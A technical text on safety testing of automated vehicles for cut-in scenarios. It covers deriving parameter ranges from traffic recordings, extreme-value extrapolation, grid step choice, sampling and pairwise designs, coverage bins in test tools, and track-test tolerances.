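According to the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI, 2024), SAKURA's results also went into ISO 34502. That standard, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2022), covers parameter variation and the sufficiency of traffic data only in informative annexes, so a developer who follows it still has to justify the cut-off.

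### Why separate limits on each parameter go wrong

The simplest range gives each parameter its own minimum and maximum. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) and *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) both allow gaps up to 90 m and range rates from −20 to 10 m/s. These limits form a rectangle on a chart of the two parameters. The other car is pulling away in a third of the rectangle, and in another 11% the cut-in is too close for the formula in Regulation No. 157 to require avoidance. Near one corner, the other car is 1 m ahead and the gap is closing at 72 km/h, which leaves 0.05 s before impact.

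Both studies also estimate how often each combination of parameter values occurs. Rare combinations at the corners of the ranges therefore have little effect on a crash rate weighted by frequency, but a test that samples all combinations equally still uses runs on them.

Rectangles can also leave out cases that matter. Suppose that gaps average 40 m with a standard deviation of 15 m, and closing speeds average 40 km/h with a standard deviation of 20 km/h. Both follow bell curves, and their correlation is 0.7 because drivers tend to leave more room when the speed difference is large. Separate 99% limits would then run from 1 to 79 m and up to 92 km/h. Compare two cut-ins:

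| | Short gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10 m | 80.5 m |
| Closing speed | 80 km/h | 94 km/h |
| TTC | 0.45 s | 3.1 s |
| TTC limit in Regulation No. 157 | 2.2 s | 2.5 s |
| Inside the separate 99% limits | Yes | No |
| Inside a joint 99% boundary | No | Yes |

The long-gap cut-in is about 8,500 times as likely as the short-gap one. It is also the better test, because a system can avoid the collision, but only by braking at almost 5 m/s² for a car still 80 m away. The separate limits exclude the long-gap cut-in and keep the short-gap one, in which nobody could stop in time.

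De Gelder and Op den Camp criticise the earlier SAKURA publications for assuming independent parameters and a particular family of distributions with preset bounds. The 2026 framework partly addresses this by giving speed difference and gap a joint distribution. De Gelder and Op den Camp also estimate a joint distribution, but report a separate minimum and maximum for each parameter. Their range for 0.1 per hour therefore includes a test vehicle at 180 km/h with another car 3.1 m ahead at 126 km/h, a TTC of 0.2 s. Many other sets of limits would also satisfy their equation. A boundary drawn through combinations of equal probability, as in the Japanese procedure, excludes such improbable combinations but is harder to write into a test specification.

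### Where the recordings come from

| Recordings | Country and roads | Cut-ins found |
|---|---|---|
| Drone videos, 16 hours, 110,000 vehicles | Germany, six motorway sites near Cologne | 2,992, of which 362 slower and close |
| One instrumented car, 63 hours, 20 drivers | Netherlands, a 50 km route on urban roads, rural roads and motorways | 297 |
| SAKURA, instrumented cars and fixed cameras | Japan, motorways | 960 in one demonstration |
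| Waymo cars, 25,906 clips of 9.1 s | United States, highways and arterial roads | 706 ahead of Waymo cars, 3,172 ahead of other vehicles |

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* uses 414,770 cut-ins. That is enough to cover most combinations of values for two parameters, but not necessarily for five.

Drivers don't notice a drone recording them, whereas a car covered in sensors might change how they behave. But the drone videos show only a short stretch of road, and de Gelder and Op den Camp stop following each vehicle 100 m before the end of it, because the vehicles ahead are already leaving the picture. *The ConScenD Dataset* notes that the German videos contain mostly fast traffic, although the regulation at the time covered systems only up to 60 km/h. The Dutch car recorded only in daylight and good weather, so parameter ranges based on its data would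 need further justification for a system that drives at night or in rain.

Zlocki, Konig and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Scenarios Parameterization for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, compared the German drone videos with the Japanese SAKURA recordings. TTC overlapped considerably between the two, but time headway differed. Some of that difference could come from the recording methods, because the Japanese data came from instrumented cars and roadside cameras instead of drones. *Comparison of Japanese and German data for internationally harmonized automated driving safety* (2022) used measurement vehicles in both countries and still found different relative speeds and distances. A limit set in TTC may therefore transfer between countries better than one set in metres, but a developer would still need local recordings to check it.

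### The dangerous end has the least data

The dangerous end of a range matters most, but it has the fewest recorded cut-ins. At ε = 0.01 per hour, 63 hours of driving should contain about 0.6 cut-ins outside the range, so setting any limit means extrapolating beyond almost all the recorded cut-ins.

De Gelder and Op den Camp show how much depends on the method of extrapolation. They estimated the lowest foreseeable ratio of the cutting-in vehicle's speed to the test vehicle's speed in two ways:

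| Cut-ins allowed outside the range | Kernel density estimate | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per hour | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 per hour | 0.10 | 0.42 |

For a test vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, the bottom row corresponds to a cutting-in vehicle travelling at either 10 or 42 km/h. Under the regulation's formula, the system would have to avoid hitting the slower vehicle if it cut in 61 m ahead, and the faster one if it cut in 27 m ahead. The estimates differ partly because the kernel estimate divides the allowance between short gaps and low speed ratios, while the extreme-value estimate applies all of it to the speed ratio. The rest of the difference comes from the shape of the tail. Beyond the most extreme recorded cut-in, the kernel estimate follows the edge of a bell curve, which the researchers chose because it makes the calculation manageable.

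Extreme-value theory offers a better reason for choosing a shape. It sets the ordinary observations aside and describes only those beyond a high threshold. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts z by which values exceed the threshold approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The probability of an excess larger than z is then

(1 + γz/β)^(−1/γ)

where β sets the scale of the tail and γ its shape. A positive γ means a heavy tail with no end point, and a negative one means that the tail stops at a definite value.

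For the speed ratio, the researchers set the threshold at 0.91 and fitted the lowest tenth of the data, about 30 cut-ins, which gave γ = 0.62 and β = 0.045. A positive γ implies a tail with no end, but a car moving forwards cannot have a speed ratio below zero, so the threshold probably isn't extreme enough for the theory to apply. The researchers cut the curve off at zero and rescaled the remainder. Without this correction, the same γ and β would put the limit for 0.01 per hour at about 0.19 instead of 0.42.

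The small sample adds uncertainty. With 30 observations, the standard error of γ is about 0.3. Changing γ by that amount in either direction, with β unchanged, shifts the limit to 0.58 or 0.31. A higher threshold would suit the theory better but leave fewer observations.

The method is also best suited to a single parameter. With several, engineers can limit one and allow every value of the others, or assume that the parameters are independent, which again includes the corners. They can also combine the parameters into one measure, such as the deceleration the test vehicle needs. A limit on that measure corresponds to a curve of gaps and closing speeds, which preserves the relationship between them.

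The researchers' simulations offer a rough check on the kernel estimate. A simulated driver facing cut-ins drawn from the fitted distribution crashed in 0.2% of them. The instrumented car met 297 cut-ins in about 6,000 km, so that driver would have a cut-in collision roughly every 10,000 km. US drivers have about one reported crash of any kind every 860,000 km, based on Kalra and Paddock's figures. Many minor crashes go unreported, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Either the distribution contains too many extreme cut-ins, or the simulated driver is worse than real drivers at avoiding crashes, perhaps because the other car appears in the lane without a visible sideways movement.

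Recording more data helps, but slowly. Under De Gelder and Op den Camp's rule of thumb, engineers need about 1/ε hours of data, in which they should expect only one cut-in beyond the limit and have a 37% chance of seeing none. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, De Gelder (2022) proposes using the expected error of the estimated distribution to judge whether a data set is complete enough. That error covers the whole distribution, where common cut-ins dominate, so a data set could score well and still provide little information about the rare ones.

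### Do drivers leave automated vehicles less room?

All these estimates assume that people will cut in ahead of automated vehicles the same way they cut in ahead of human-driven ones. In May 2026, Alhuraish and colleagues tested that assumption with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings from Waymo's cars. They compared 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car with 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles within 75 m of the Waymo car.

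| | Ahead of Waymo cars | Ahead of human-driven vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the cutting-in vehicle | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The median gap was 2 m shorter ahead of Waymo cars. That is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the spread of gaps in either group. The difference remained among vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, where the median was 7.51 m ahead of Waymo cars and 9.25 m in the other group.

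The researchers suggest that drivers either take advantage of a car that they know will yield or have come to see a short gap ahead of it as safe. The recordings can't show what the drivers intended or whether they had noticed that the car was automated. Waymo cars may also differ from nearby cars in lane, surrounding traffic and following distance, all of which affect the available gaps. The recordings come from particular cities, including San Francisco and Phoenix, and the 25 m search limit excludes longer gaps in both groups.

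Some of the measurements are also hard to reconcile. The paper gives a median minimum distance of 12.1 m during the lane change ahead of Waymo cars, but the minimum cannot be larger than the 7.58 m gap at entry. The difference is about one car length, so one of the figures may have been measured between the vehicles' centres. The paper also reports that drivers approach Waymo cars at higher closing speeds, but by its own definition, the positive speed difference means that the cutting-in vehicle was faster and pulling away, as it was in most of these events.

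The most relevant result for test ranges is that the share of gaps under 5 m was lower ahead of Waymo cars. If both differences are real, an exposure distribution taken from human traffic contains too few moderately close cut-ins and too many very close ones. The probabilities within the range would then need to change, but its lower limit might not. Developers can check this only after deployment, using recordings from their own vehicles, and would have to repeat the check as other drivers get used to those vehicles.

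### Limits set by experts and by law

Experts can set parameter ranges without traffic recordings. *The ConScenD Dataset* describes this knowledge-based approach as more efficient than a data-driven one, but at risk of not reflecting real traffic. A data-driven approach avoids that risk but performs poorly if the recordings lack variety.

Expert limits can add tests that a range estimated from traffic data might exclude, such as Euro NCAP's two speed pairs from 2020. The slower pair has a speed ratio of 0.20 and the faster pair 0.58. With 0.1 cut-ins per hour allowed outside the range, both of de Gelder and Op den Camp's estimates would exclude both tests. At 0.01 per hour, the kernel estimate would include both, while the extreme-value estimate would still exclude the slower pair. Any driver can imagine a car pulling out of a slow queue, so an expert can include this ordinary danger without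 knowing how often it happens.

Traffic data have the clearest advantage over expert judgement when someone has to defend a limit. A manufacturer that excludes gaps under 3 m can use the data to show how rarely they occur, and an authority can check the calculation. Expert judgement can't be checked in the same way, and experts may remember dramatic events better than common ones. Estimating a crash rate also requires the exposure distribution, meaning how often different parameter values occur in traffic, which experts can't supply.

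Testers can combine the two approaches. For any closing speed, they can use the regulation's formula to set the smallest gap to test, however rarely such a gap occurs, so they don't have to extrapolate the lower end of the gap range. The formula doesn't give a minimum speed for the other car, so they still need recordings or a limit set by the authority for that. With only 63 hours of driving recorded, a limit set openly by the authority is easier to defend than a choice between 0.10 and 0.42.

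## Choosing the grid step and the number of cases

Once each parameter has a range, engineers have to decide how finely to divide it. United Nations Regulation No. 157 contains one such grid. Data sheets in an annex, based on performance model 1, show the simulated cut-ins that a lane keeping system must avoid at speeds up to 60 km/h. They have a separate set of charts for each test-vehicle speed of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 km/h.

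The charts are spaced 10 km/h apart, so a test vehicle at 45 km/h falls between two sets. If the cutting-in vehicle holds its speed, the outcome for the reference driver in performance model 1 depends on the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed. The test vehicle's own speed only limits how large the closing speed can be, so an engineer can work out the result at 45 km/h from the charts for 50 km/h. But a real system may change its following distance or the way it filters sensor data as it speeds up, so good results at 40 and 50 km/h don't guarantee one at 45 km/h. Extending the charts to the current limit of 130 km/h at the same spacing would take 12 speeds instead of five.

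### How quickly the cases multiply

A grid with n values for each of k parameters has nᵏ cases. If the parameters have different numbers of values, the total is the product of those numbers. For example:

| Parameter | Range | Step | Values | Values with half the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5 to 60 m | 5 m | 12 | 23 |
| Test vehicle's speed | 60 to 130 km/h | 10 km/h | 8 | 15 |
| Closing speed | 10 to 60 km/h | 10 km/h | 6 | 11 |
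| Sideways speed | 0.5 to 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 3 | 5 |
| **Cases** | | | **1,728** | **18,975** |

Halving a parameter's step turns its n values into 2n − 1. Halving the step of all k parameters therefore multiplies the number of cases by almost 2ᵏ when n is large, and 2ᵏ is 16 for four parameters. Here the factor is only 11 because each parameter has few values.

Fuchs (2026), in *Methoden zur Ermittlung der Aussagekraft eines Logischen Szenarios im Absicherungs- und Freigabeprozess*, gives an example with a pedestrian and four parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and starting point, and rain intensity. With 20 values of each, Fuchs arrives at more than 90,000 cases, or 1,500 hours of simulation at one minute per case, but the full grid has 20⁴ = 160,000 cases, which would take about 2,700 hours. A thousand simulators running in parallel could finish that in under three hours,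 so a full grid of four parameters is practical, even if engineers have to repeat it for every new software version.

A full grid of every parameter that might matter is too large to test. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, rule out testing all combinations. Weber, Frerichs and Eberle, in *Which Scenarios Need to be Tested to Ensure Automated Driving Safety*, cite another calculation by Amersbach and Winner, which gives about 8 × 10²³ cases for a cut-in. Running them at a million cases per second would take 25 billion years.

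That total depends on how many values each parameter has, and Amersbach and Winner chose those numbers by judgement because no data showed the spacing needed. Weber and colleagues list 22 parameters that could influence their own version of the cut-in. With 22 parameters, an average of about 12 values each gives a total of 8 × 10²³. Six values each would reduce the total by a factor of several million, so the figure is better evidence of how fast grids grow than of how many tests a vehicle needs.

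Amersbach and Winner also estimated how many scenarios would correspond to the distance that a purely statistical proof of safety requires, and how many developers could feasibly simulate. The required number was about ten times the feasible one. More computers could close that gap, but the comparison also depends on a representative catalogue of scenarios and good enough sensor simulations, both of which Amersbach and Winner list among the remaining problems.

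### What one step leaves undecided

Regulation No. 157 requires a system to avoid the collision if the gap in metres exceeds v²/12 + 0.35v, where v is the closing speed in m/s. This limit is 14.2 m at 40 km/h and 20.9 m at 50 km/h, so a 10 km/h step moves it by almost 7 m. For a gap between those two values, the system must avoid the collision at 40 km/h but not at 50 km/h, and the grid has no case in between.

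How much this leaves untested depends on where the grid values happen to fall:

| Gap | Duty applies up to a closing speed of | Highest closing speed tested within the duty | Untested part of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 32.6 km/h | 30 km/h | 2.6 km/h |
| 15 m | 41.3 km/h | 40 km/h | 1.3 km/h |
| 20 m | 48.7 km/h | 40 km/h | 8.7 km/h |
| 25 m | 55.3 km/h | 50 km/h | 5.3 km/h |
| 30 m | 61.2 km/h | 60 km/h | 1.2 km/h |

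Even so, this grid is good at detecting a system that is weak everywhere. A system that responds after 0.35 s and then brakes at a constant rate must brake at 5.75 m/s² or more to pass all the cases in which the duty applies, which is close to the 6 m/s² in the formula. The case with a 30 m gap and a closing speed of 60 km/h sets this minimum because it lies just inside the boundary. A system that brakes less hard would fail that case even if it easily passed the one at 20 m and 40 km/h.

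A local fault is much easier to miss. If a software error delays braking only at closing speeds between 42 and 48 km/h, the system could pass every test in the grid and still hit a car that cuts in 20 m ahead at a closing speed of 45 km/h.

Engineers can use the same formula to balance the gap and closing-speed steps. Reducing the gap step to 1 m adds little if the closing speed still rises by 10 km/h at a time. Near 45 km/h, a 3 km/h change in closing speed has about the same effect on the boundary as a 2 m change in the gap. At 60 km/h, the equivalent speed change is 2.3 km/h, so the speed step should shrink as the closing speed rises.

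Engineers can also place the cases relative to the boundary, for example by testing gaps 0.5, 2, 5 and 10 m above it at each closing speed. With six closing speeds, this takes 24 cases, compared with 72 in the grid of 12 gaps. This method tests the boundary at every chosen speed, but gives less information about longer gaps, where a system might brake harder than necessary. It also ties the test to one definition of a preventable collision.

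### When a grid can prove the space safe

In a slide presentation, researchers at Toyota Research Institute of North America discussed testing from a table of parameter values. Such a table is easy to use and shows whether a new software version is better than the old one. But they also asked how engineers know that the spacing between values is good enough, and what that spacing guarantees.

One guarantee is available if the result of a test changes gradually. It requires a *safety margin* for each case, a number that is positive if the system passes and zero or negative if it fails. For a cut-in, the margin could be the gap at the start minus the gap the system needs to avoid a collision. The argument has three steps:

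1. Rescale the parameters so that the grid has the same step h in every direction.
2. Find the point furthest from any case. It lies in the middle of a grid cell, h/2 from the nearest case along each of the k axes. By Pythagoras, the distance is √(k × (h/2)²), or h√k/2.
3. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Between the nearest case and any untested point, it can then fall by at most L × h × √k/2.

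If every margin in the grid is larger than L × h × √k/2, no untested case within the grid can fail. If all the margins around a cell are smaller than that, the results don't rule out a failure in the middle of the cell.

Suppose a system performs exactly as the regulation's formula assumes, and the grid has a 5 m step in the gap and a 10 km/h step in the closing speed. Measured in steps, the grid spacing is h = 1. One step in the gap changes the margin by 5 m, and one step in the closing speed changes it by up to 8.7 m, at the top of a range that ends at 60 km/h. Combining the two gives L = √(5² + 8.7²), or about 10 m per step. With two parameters, every margin therefore has to exceed 10 × √2/2, or about 7.1 m.

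At a closing speed of 40 km/h, this system needs 14.2 m to avoid a collision, so its margin exceeds the required 7.1 m only if the gap is longer than 21.3 m. At gaps between 14.2 and 21.3 m, the system passes every tested case, but the grid is too coarse to prove that it would pass the untested cases between grid points. Halving both steps halves the required margin to about 3.5 m and takes almost four times as many cases. No finite grid can prove that this system is safe all the way to the boundary, because its margin falls to zero there. A fine enough grid could prove this for a better system that still has some margin at the boundary.

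Extra parameters make the condition harder to meet. Going from two parameters to eight doubles √k, so the required margin doubles even if L stays the same. L will usually rise too, since each new parameter adds another way for the margin to change.

### Switching logic and neural networks

The proof depends on L, which engineers can't obtain from the grid itself. The difference between the results of two neighbouring cases gives only the average slope between them, so it wouldn't reveal a sharp dip halfway. Neurohr and colleagues noted that safety arguments often assume gradual change, but that assumption needs evidence from another source, such as an analysis of the software.

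For a simple driver model with perfect perception, an engineer can derive L from the equations. Real driving software also makes yes-or-no decisions, which can make L very large. Suppose a system brakes if the gap is longer than 17.3 m and changes lanes if it is shorter, and the lane change leaves 3 m less room than braking would. Cut-ins with gaps of 17.25 and 17.35 m then have margins about 3 m apart, so L is at least 30 m per metre. If the tester varies only the gap, with a step of 5 m, every margin has to exceed 30 × 5/2 = 75 m, but the longest gap in the grid is only 60 m. If the decision switches at an exact value, the margin jumps there and no finite L exists.

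*DiCriTest* (2025) describes a method for generating test scenarios that uses this sensitivity. In highly sensitive scenarios, a slight change in the parameters can produce markedly different behaviour. The method makes small variations to these scenarios to find dangerous cases more efficiently than random sampling would. A fixed grid is unreliable around such scenarios because the behaviour can change sharply between grid points.

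Perception is another source of sudden changes. A neural network that detects vehicles in camera images learns from examples, and no simple equation links its output to distance. It might recognise a car at 20 m and 25 m but miss it at 22 m because of a reflection or an unusual angle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that it is generally unclear whether the results of two similar cases also hold for cases between them.

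In *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022) formalised and evaluated the step from continuous parameters to discrete test values for driving functions that contain deep neural networks. According to *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), they showed that a grid can miss scenarios more critical than any it includes.

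Despite this finding, grids are still useful for systems with neural networks, because they reveal real failures and general weakness. But a tester can't conclude from a row of passes that the whole interval is safe. One partial remedy is to test planning and braking on a grid with perfect perception, and to test perception separately on a much larger set of images. The margin is then more likely to change gradually across the grid. However, separate tests can miss the effect of a brief detection error just as the planner is about to make a decision, which is when such an error matters most.

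### Failures smaller than a grid cell

Calculating how often a grid misses a failure region of a given size does not require any assumption about gradual change. Suppose the region is a cube in three parameters, with sides half a grid step long. If the grid is placed at random, the chance that one of its values falls within the region's range is ½ for each parameter. A case must fall within the range for all three parameters, which has a chance of ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%, so the grid misses the region 87.5% of the time.

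In general, if the region's width is a fraction f of the step, with f no greater than 1, the grid misses it with probability 1 − fᵏ:

| Parameters | Region half a step wide | Region 80% of a step wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% missed | 20% missed |
| 2 | 75% | 36% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 49% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 74% |

If a grid has steps of 5 m for the gap, 10 km/h for the closing speed and 0.5 m/s for the sideways speed, a region half a step wide in each parameter can lie between the test points. It might run from 20.5 to 23 m, from 41 to 46 km/h and from 1.1 to 1.35 m/s. A system could crash in every cut-in in that region, all of which would look ordinary in traffic, and still pass every test in the grid.

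Halving all three steps takes about eight times as many runs, but it makes this region a full step wide, so the finer grid always includes a case inside it. Running eight copies of the original grid, each shifted at random, takes the same number of runs but still misses the region 34% of the time, since 0.875⁸ = 0.34. If testers know the size of the smallest failure region they want to find, an evenly refined grid is better than randomly shifted copies of the original.

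Testers rarely know the size of a failure region, and its random placement relative to the grid is also an assumption. Most grids use round numbers. If a developer tunes a system at exactly 20 m and 40 km/h, failures are more likely to remain between the grid values than at them. An authority can prevent such tuning by shifting the whole grid by a random amount before the test, for example to 22.3, 27.3 and 32.3 m. The number of cases and the spacing stay the same, but the developer can't prepare for the exact values.

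### Other ways to use the same number of runs

A full grid of 1,000 cases in three parameters tests only ten values of each. *Latin hypercube sampling* instead divides the range of each parameter into 1,000 equal strips, draws one value from every strip, and combines the values of the three parameters at random. The 1,000 cases then include 1,000 different values each of the gap, the closing speed and the sideways speed.

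Which of the two is better depends on the shape of the failure region. Suppose that a fault occurs only at gaps within a band 3% as wide as the gap range, whatever the other two values are. Another fault might require particular values of all three parameters. The chances of missing each kind of region with 1,000 runs are as follows:

| Failure region | Randomly placed full grid | Latin hypercube |
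|---|---|---|
| 3% of the gap range, any other values | 70% | 0% |
| Cube, 5% of each range | 87.5% | About 88% |
| Cube, 10% of each range | 0% | About 36% |

The Latin hypercube is much better at finding a fault that depends on one parameter, because around 30 of its cases fall within the 3% band. The grid is better at finding the larger cube, which is exactly one grid step wide. The two designs perform almost equally on the smaller cube. On average, 1,000 × 0.05³ = 0.125 cases fall inside it, so no design that treats the whole space equally can find it more than 12.5% of the time. To find it more often, testers need more runs or a method that uses early results to choose later cases.

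*Low-discrepancy sequences* spread the cases more evenly than random draws and don't need the total number of cases to be set in advance. Discrepancy is the largest difference, over all boxes in the parameter space, between the share of cases in a box and the share of the space it occupies. The Halton sequence, one of the simplest, halves the range of the first parameter and then keeps halving the pieces. For a gap of 5 to 60 m, the first five values are 32.5, 18.75, 46.25, 11.9 and 39.4 m. The second parameter uses thirds instead of halves and the third uses fifths, so that the values don't line up in a regular pattern.

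A Halton sequence is convenient when the budget is uncertain, because the tester can stop after 700 cases or extend it to 1,300 and the cases will be fairly evenly spread either way. Halving the step of a three-parameter grid takes about eight times as many runs. The 12.5% limit for the small cube also applies to a Halton sequence if the tester shifts it at random.

Weber and colleagues divide each parameter's distribution in traffic into slices of equal probability and test the median of each slice, so the steps are smaller where cut-ins are more common. In the previous section's invented example, gaps averaged 40 m with a standard deviation of 15 m. With ten slices, the shortest gap tested would be 15.3 m, and 5% of cut-ins would be closer than that. With 20 slices, the shortest would still be 10.6 m. This spacing represents ordinary traffic well but includes too few of the cut-ins most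 likely to end in a crash.

#### Pairwise combinations

Pairwise testing takes a different approach. Instead of running every combination of all the values, testers choose a set of cases in which every pair of values appears at least once. It suits parameters with a few distinct values, such as the type of vehicle. For example, six runs are enough to include every pair of values from the earlier 48-run programme for Regulation No. 157:

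| Run | Cutting-in vehicle's speed | Distance | Closing speed | Sideways speed | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held | Short | Low | Low | Car |
| 2 | Held | Long | High | High | Motorcycle |
| 3 | Rising | Short | Low | High | Motorcycle |
| 4 | Rising | Long | High | Low | Car |
| 5 | Falling | Short | High | Low | Motorcycle |
| 6 | Falling | Long | Low | High | Car |

If a system fails whenever a motorcycle brakes after cutting in, run 5 reveals it. But none of the six runs combines a short gap with a high closing speed and a high sideways speed, which is the most demanding combination for the brakes. Whether a cut-in is preventable depends on these three parameters together, so a pairwise set is a poor choice for them. A full grid makes more sense for the gap and the two speeds, and pairwise combinations for parameters such as the type of vehicle, the lighting and the side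 it cuts in from.

Testers can require every combination of three values, or of any larger number t, which is known as *t-wise coverage*. For their motorway scenarios, Weber and colleagues calculated how many cases this takes, both for the complete system and when engineers test functions such as perception and planning separately:

| Coverage | Complete system | Functions tested separately |
|---|---|---|
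| Every combination of 3 values | 1.4 million | 30,000 |
| Every combination of 10 values | 9 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹² |

At one minute per case, simulating the smallest of these sets would take 500 hours, and the largest about 170 million years. The choice of t therefore matters far more than separating the functions. It should reflect how many conditions must coincide for a system to fail, but nobody can know that number in advance for a new driving system.

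#### Measured comparisons

In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues compared some of these choices on an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. They created 50 faulty versions of the system and counted how many each set of simulated tests detected. Their scenarios had 31 parameters, and experts had divided each continuous parameter into three sub-ranges. A full grid with three values of each parameter would have 6 × 10¹⁴ cases if all 31 could be combined freely.

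The researchers produced three pairwise sets and repeated the random draws ten times:

| How the values of continuous parameters were chosen | Cases | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed value in each sub-range | 80 | Baseline |
| A random value in each sub-range | 80 | Significantly more |
| A random value from the whole range | 30 | About as many as the baseline |

The first two rows compare sets with the same number of cases. Both sets cover the same pairs of sub-ranges, but the one with random values detected more faults, with a large effect and a p-value below 0.005. The third set matched the baseline with fewer than half as many cases. The geometry of Latin hypercubes would suggest these results, since a fixed value repeatedly tests the same point in a sub-range, while random values also test other points.

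In smaller sets of seven cases, where each feature had to appear only once, random values in the sub-ranges did better than fixed ones, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The study doesn't include a Latin hypercube, a low-discrepancy sequence or a full grid. It uses artificial faults, and a cruise control is simpler than a system that handles cut-ins by itself. The results are still a good reason not to use the same middle value in every run.

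In *Arama Metotları Kullanılarak AEB Senaryolarına Yönelik Parametrizasyon Tabanlı Senaryo Üretimi ve Analizi*, Zengin, Derebaşı and colleagues compared a full grid of test cases with smaller combinatorial sets for automatic emergency braking. They varied the car's speed, the deceleration of the vehicle ahead and the time to collision (TTC). In the full grid, 53.13% of cases ended with less than 2 m between the vehicles. One combinatorial method gave almost the same share, 53.19%, while another gave 63.26%.

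The sets contained different numbers of cases, so these percentages don't show which method finds the most failures per run. But the share of near-collisions varied by ten percentage points even though the simulated braking system was the same in every set. A pass rate from a grid or a pairwise set therefore depends on the chosen cases as well as the vehicle, and doesn't measure how often the vehicle would crash in traffic.

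### Coverage bins in industrial tools

Industrial test tools often count cases in *bins*, which are intervals of a parameter, instead of checking whether a run used an exact value. This works for recorded drives and for simulations in which the other vehicles react, since neither will produce a gap of exactly 20 m on demand. Foretellix's *Vehicle Cut In evaluation scenario*, part of the documentation for a commercial tool, searches a drive for cut-ins and sorts each one into bins such as these:

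| Quantity | Range | Bin width |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the start of the lane change | 0 to 200 m | 10 m |
| Relative speed at the start of the lane change | −70 to 35 mph | 10 mph |
| Highest sideways speed | −3 to 3 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Duration of the lane change | 0 to 5 s | 1 s |
| TTC at the end of the lane change | 0 to 6 s | 0.5 s |

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of bins that contain at least one run. Empty bins show testers what they have not tried. If no run has a distance under 10 m, for example, they can add such runs.

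A full bin is much weaker evidence, because one run at its easiest corner fills it and every harder cut-in in the same bin then counts as covered. For example, in the bin for distances of 10 to 20 m and closing speeds of 20 to 30 mph (32 to 48 km/h), a test vehicle that responds immediately needs to brake at 2 m/s² at the easiest corner and 9 m/s² at the hardest, which is close to the physical limit.

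The percentage also depends on whether the tool counts bins separately or in combination. With 20 bins for distance and 11 for relative speed, 20 well-chosen runs can fill all 31 bins, for 100% coverage. But there are 220 combinations of the two, and 20 runs can fill at most 20 of them, or 9%. With bins half as wide, the same runs would fill at most 20 of 840 combinations, or 2.4%. Two companies can therefore compare their coverage only if they use the same bins and count them in the same way.

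Some bins cannot fill under a tool's default settings. Foretellix provides 31 one-second bins for time headway, from 0 to 31 s, but by default the tool recognises a cut-in only if the other vehicle stays within 5 s of the test vehicle. About 26 of the bins will therefore stay empty unless the user changes that limit. The user has to remove such bins before the coverage percentage is meaningful, and choosing which bins to treat as impossible can raise the reported coverage without any new tests.

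Coverage also doesn't depend on whether the vehicle passed. A collision can fill a coverage bin just as a smooth stop can, and the tool lists the lowest TTC during the run separately, as a performance indicator. A simple count gives common cut-ins no more weight than rare ones. A vehicle with 95% coverage could therefore have crashed in half its runs, and the missing 5% could contain most of the cut-ins it will meet on the road.

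## Running the cases on a track and in simulation

A planned case is an exact set of numbers, but a track run only comes close to them. The cutting-in vehicle is usually a soft, car-shaped target on a low robot platform, which the test vehicle can hit without serious damage. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), which rates adaptive cruise control, still uses the two cut-in speed pairs from 2020. A typical run has these steps:

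1. The laboratory fits both vehicles with satellite positioning and records their positions and speeds at least 100 times a second on a shared clock.
2. The driver switches on the cruise control at least 10 s before the test vehicle would reach the target, which is travelling more slowly in the next lane.
3. At a set trigger point, the platform follows a programmed path into the test vehicle's lane.
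4. The run ends when the vehicles touch or the test vehicle has slowed to the target's speed.
5. Software calculates the gap and TTC from the recordings.

Protocols specify TTC at different moments. Euro NCAP gives it for the end of the lane change, assuming that the test vehicle hasn't braked. ASEAN NCAP's *Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance*, from the rating programme for South-East Asia, starts the lane change when the measured TTC falls to 2.0 s. The prescribed paths make it possible to compare the tests, here for a target 1.9 m wide in lanes of 3.5 m:

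| | Euro NCAP, slower test | Euro NCAP, faster test | ASEAN NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test vehicle and target speeds | 50 and 10 km/h | 120 and 70 km/h | 80 and 50 km/h |
| TTC in the protocol | 0 s, at the end | 1.5 s, at the end | 2.0 s, at the start |
| Duration of the lane change | 5.2 s | 3.1 s | 4.6 s |
| Gap at the start | 58 m | 64 m | 17 m |
| TTC at the start | 5.2 s | 4.6 s | 2.0 s |
| TTC when the target reaches the lane marking | 3.5 s | 3.6 s | 0.5 s |

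The ASEAN NCAP test has the longest specified TTC but is by far the hardest. A test vehicle that did not respond until the target reached the marking would have to brake at about 8.5 m/s², compared with 2 m/s² or less in the Euro NCAP tests.

### How tolerances change the TTC

Euro NCAP's cruise control tests follow its general test procedures unless their own protocol differs. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets these limits, which apply until the test vehicle's system first intervenes:

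| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Test vehicle's speed | Up to 1.0 km/h above the planned speed |
| Car target's speed | ±1.0 km/h |
| Test vehicle's sideways position | ±0.05 m on a straight path |
| Car target's sideways position | ±0.10 m |
| Accuracy of measured speeds | 0.1 km/h |
| Accuracy of measured positions | 0.03 m |

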